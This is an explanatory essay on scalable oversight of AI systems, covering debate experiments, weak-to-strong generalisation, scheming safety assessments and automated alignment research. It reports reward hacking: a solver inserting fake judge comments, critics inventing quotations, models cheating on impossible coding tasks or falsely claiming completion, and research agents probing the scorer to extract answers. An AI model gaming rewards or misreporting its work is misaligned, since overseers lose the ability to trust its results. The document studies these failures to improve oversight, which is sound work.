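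Many experiments also compared debate with a weak alternative called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed that consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Some of debate's apparent advantage therefore comes from forcing the consultant to defend so many wrong answers.

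### How the gap in ability matters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues, measured how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap between two AI systems grows. It expresses the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 10 games out of 11. In four games, a weaker model supervised a stronger one, either directly or through a chain of models in between. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in a game of social deception, 10.0% in finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps, and no one knows how well they apply outside the games.

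Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker judge that can see the whole task. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge saw the proposer argue for its solution without a critic. This is a fairer version of consultancy because the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself.

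| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
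| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The third pair gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and the changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions.

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the last pair had a larger gap than the third but gained nothing. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic. This explanation is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues derived it from only five pairs.

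Further rounds of debate made no measurable difference in these tests. A single objection produced nearly all of the gain, so debate helped hardly more than the AI critique that people already use for code. That may be because the tasks suited critique. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can test it at once, and there is nothing left to debate. In theory, debate should help most when the judge can't settle the first objection, but these experiments provide little evidence about such cases.

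### Human judges against Claude Opus 4.5

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Each side made three statements of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

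In a study by Carro and colleagues, participants chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a separate group that talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate is a viable way for humans to oversee stronger systems.

That conclusion is too optimistic. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the debate mostly undid the harm from false beliefs. The percentages fit a group in which 53 of 92 people were right at the end, a result that guessing could produce. The consultancy group also began about ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. The two groups finished only nine points apart, which could well be chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their own statistical test doesn't support this. The questions were about facts,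 so Claude's advantage was still largely knowledge, even though nobody had hidden a text.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. With weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of AI judges did not improve significantly. Among individual AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

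### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly for training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw criticism of the solution from a copy of the model, and this critic gained whatever the solver lost.

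Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although the judge kept giving it higher marks. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

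The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers penalised it for exceeding a limit of at most 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached with a single objection. So further rounds can help, at least when the judge is too weak to check the objection alone.

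Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. They also used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, and this critic improved only slowly. That fits poorly with the original idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller model. Debate made the solver more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the smaller model could solve most of its problems before training, and they think this led Wells's team to limit how much the model could reason. It is unclear whether that explains the different results.

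The DeepMind run was an experiment on an earlier-generation model, and its published account doesn't report that Google trains its released models this way. Bodkin and colleagues also found no frontier company using debate in production. The automated code review at OpenAI and Anthropic resembles the first exchange of a debate, in which one model writes code and another objects to it, but an engineer who doubts an objection still has to investigate it.

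## What if a task has no clear test of correctness?

An engineer who doubts an AI reviewer's objection can often check it by running the code. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, have no such test or clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about them. One leading proposal for making very powerful AI systems safe is to have AI agents do more and more of the necessary research, much of which is fuzzy.

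### Tasks that people judge well and badly

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph shows a bus, yet people almost always judge correctly. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute put writing in the same group because human ratings of it are reliable enough to train on.

They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed, meaning that people tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a hundred people guess the length of a corridor. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average is close to the truth. But if a mirror at the far end makes the corridor look twice as long, the average will be badly wrong however many people guess. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies so differently at least revealed that something was unsettled, whereas when everyone makes the same mistake,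 their agreement looks like a reason for confidence.

Science often recovers from such mistakes, but it can take decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

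### Judging whether a new AI system is safe

Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and must decide whether to use it. One danger is scheming, in which a system strategically pursues a hidden goal. The company needs what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming. The estimate should be calibrated, so that of the systems rated 99% likely not to be scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming.

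Nobody can safely check the estimate by putting the system in charge of something important and waiting to see what it does. A manager can fix a bad roster after one short-staffed night, but a scheming system might do irreparable harm the first time. Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals inside the network. They then have to judge how much these reveal about what the new system would do in situations they can't safely create.

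Much can depend on that judgement. Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It assumed that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), and they challenged the assumption about stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The fault was accidental, and nobody had tried to hide it. A model that did something similar on purpose might need some stealth to get its change approved, but probably not as much as the most skilled humans have. If so,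 the tests of stealth could all be accurate without showing that the model was safe.

### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if every AI agent involved is trying to help:

1. AI agents do much of the research behind the assessment, and the company relies on it to decide whether to use the next system.
2. The research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The main ones are deciding what tests reveal about real behaviour and combining pieces of evidence whose errors are related.
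3. The assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents write it.
4. These errors will be harder to find in the agents' work than in human work.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors. Here, the company might discover the error only by using a dangerous system.

Conclusion: the company could sincerely believe that a dangerous system is safe.

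Without the fourth premise, the argument would apply equally to human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for this premise. Training on human approval favours the errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents produce more research than people can read carefully, copies of one model tend to share errors, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

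These reasons plausibly explain how a false assessment could survive careful review, but the paper doesn't measure how often that would happen. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the job 29% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and researchers caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the results are weak evidence about errors that nobody can check.

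A company could protect itself by giving less weight to research by AI agents. That would make the research less useful, and it would not be enough if the errors in different studies were related.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose agents write ten studies that each conclude the new system is safe, and each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. For simplicity, assume that one correct study is enough to establish the conclusion, so the company is mistaken only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

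Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, every study is wrong. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, so its chance of being wrong when the assumption is true must be 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that all n studies are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)ⁿ.

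| Number of studies | Risk if errors are independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.0% |

With ten studies, the true risk is 500 million times the estimate that assumes independent errors. Yet the uncertainty stated in each study is accurate, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to correct. General scepticism doesn't solve the problem either. A reader who gave each study a 50% chance of being wrong, but still treated the errors as independent, would put the risk at about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the true figure.

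If people know about the shared assumption, they should test it instead of commissioning more studies. Reducing its chance of being false from 5% to 1% would cut the risk to about a fifth of what it was, while a hundred more studies that relied on it would make almost no difference. Connections that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be related even when no two of them are. For example, two coin tosses could determine which of three studies are wrong: study A if the first coin lands heads, study B if the second does, and study C if the coins match. Any two of the studies would both be wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were unrelated. But all three would also be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three unrelated studies would be.

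AI systems from different companies make related errors of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for related checks in an audit, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth about two independent forecasters. This comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and some outcomes surprise every forecaster. The models are also old, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models shared more errors.

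### Why dividing the question doesn't remove the risk

Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves people with some that have no clear test of correctness, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about the new system. The split is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider that an open question.

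Even perfect answers about the parts might not be enough to judge the whole. Suppose ten people each check one of the ten studies, and each correctly reports that it has a 90% chance of being right. Whoever combines the reports can't tell from them whether the overall risk is 5% or one in ten billion. That depends on what the studies have in common, which nobody who read only one of them could know.

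The planner could add a question about shared assumptions, and safety engineers already draw networks that show which claims depend on which. These methods cover only the connections that somebody thinks of. In a debate, the opposing model could point out a shared assumption, but if it is a copy of the model that wrote the studies, it might make the same assumption. An agent could pick out a few key studies for people to examine, but people would have to trust its choice.

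### Training on work that people can judge

Developers can avoid judging fuzzy work directly by training a model on related work that people can judge, then relying on generalisation, where the model applies what it learned to new kinds of task. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that should design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, whose results are known. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict the results of flawed tests. Developers also can't measure how well the training carried over unless they can judge the experiments the agent designs, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

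In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model that a DeepMind team had trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were already disagreeing in about 2018 over whether good behaviour would carry over to much more capable systems. Better models probably generalise better, as Irving accepts, so Sparrow is weak evidence about current ones. His main worry is that nobody has data from systems far beyond human ability.

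Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem by letting a weak AI model stand in for people. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, making some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's answers. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the strong model ends up better than its weak teacher. To measure it, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers and calculated the performance gap recovered:

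(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the copy trained on correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student can surpass its teacher because it may already be able to do the task and only need the teacher's answers to show which task people want. The student has no pattern to copy if the teacher's mistakes are random, but it can learn a mistake that the teacher always makes on a certain kind of question. People make consistent mistakes like this when they judge tasks that are hard to supervise.

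When a teacher at the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4, a far stronger model, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Strong models recovered much less of the gap on the fuzziest task tested, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a student can become confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots, so its confidence doesn't show that it has avoided the teacher's mistakes.

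Burns and colleagues expect the real problem to differ from their experiment in at least two ways. A very capable model may understand people well enough to learn to predict their judgements, including the mistaken ones. Human-level ability may also be easy to bring out in current models because they were trained on a great deal of human-level work, but people haven't written any superhuman work to train models on.

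### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did research on weak-to-strong generalisation. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, a kind of task on which weak-to-strong generalisation had been poor in 2023. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had recovered 97%.

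The agents had several advantages over the researchers, including many more hours of work and unlimited submissions of predictions for scoring, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. With enough attempts, a method can score well partly by luck. The agents' best method still recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. Another leading method did well on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

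The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to identify the correct answer. In a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak one whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The researchers checked the agents' real ideas in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect checking to become harder if agents produce stranger ideas.

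People chose both the problem and the score, and Anthropic picked this problem because success on it has a single objective measure. The experiment shows that AI agents can do excellent research on supervising AI systems when the goal is clear. It doesn't test whether the agents can decide what the goal should be, or whether a high score means what people hope it means.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each kind had three to five tests, because improvement on a single test did not carry over to others. With several tests, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which experienced researchers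 had offered ideas. But the agents could try about 150 methods per problem and learn from the results, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs.

This time the approach also worked on a production model. An agent used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the ten problems. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of extending them further. Someone still has to do the fuzzy task of deciding whether ten sets of tests cover the ways a new system could be dangerous.

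### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Jan Leike, who works on these problems at Anthropic, has long been more optimistic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that judging research is easier than doing it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

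That figure is less impressive than it looks. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, so two committees that accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may have shared biases. Leike's better argument is that if research on AI safety were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and research by humans would struggle too.

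In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike adds that people only need an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and that they have reason to trust, so they don't have to supervise a superintelligent system directly. The AI researcher would work in their own field, so they could read and understand what it did, and it could then work out how to make more powerful systems safe. Researchers can already measure progress on many parts of the problem, including weak-to-strong generalisation. But Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and doesn't really know why.

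Leike's case is strongest for individual studies, which experts can read and other agents can repeat. It is weaker for a safety assessment that combines hundreds of studies. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would expose flukes. But a reader pointed out in reply to the essay that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. People could avoid much of this problem if the assessment depended on a few results they fully understood.

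### Tests with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on fuzzy tasks for which somebody knows the right answer. Sandwiching would suit tasks that only experts judge well. Researchers could also use finished projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. They would give an agent the notes from halfway through a project and compare its next steps with the human team's.

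Researchers could test whether agents can combine related evidence by asking them to forecast events that depend on one another, such as floods in neighbouring towns. An agent that treated the floods as independent would badly underestimate the chance that both towns flood. In another proposed experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. This would measure the detection rate across a whole body of research, but only for the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.

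Bowkis and colleagues also suggest condensing the research itself. An agent would replace a thousand studies, for example, with a handful of new results, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would try to predict the original studies' conclusions from those results alone, and developers would train the first agent to make these predictions more accurate. The score would reward agreement with the original studies, so if all thousand relied on a false assumption, the condensed version could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and be just as wrong. But people would have time to examine a handful of results properly, and they would be more likely to notice a shared assumption that way than by skimming a thousand papers.
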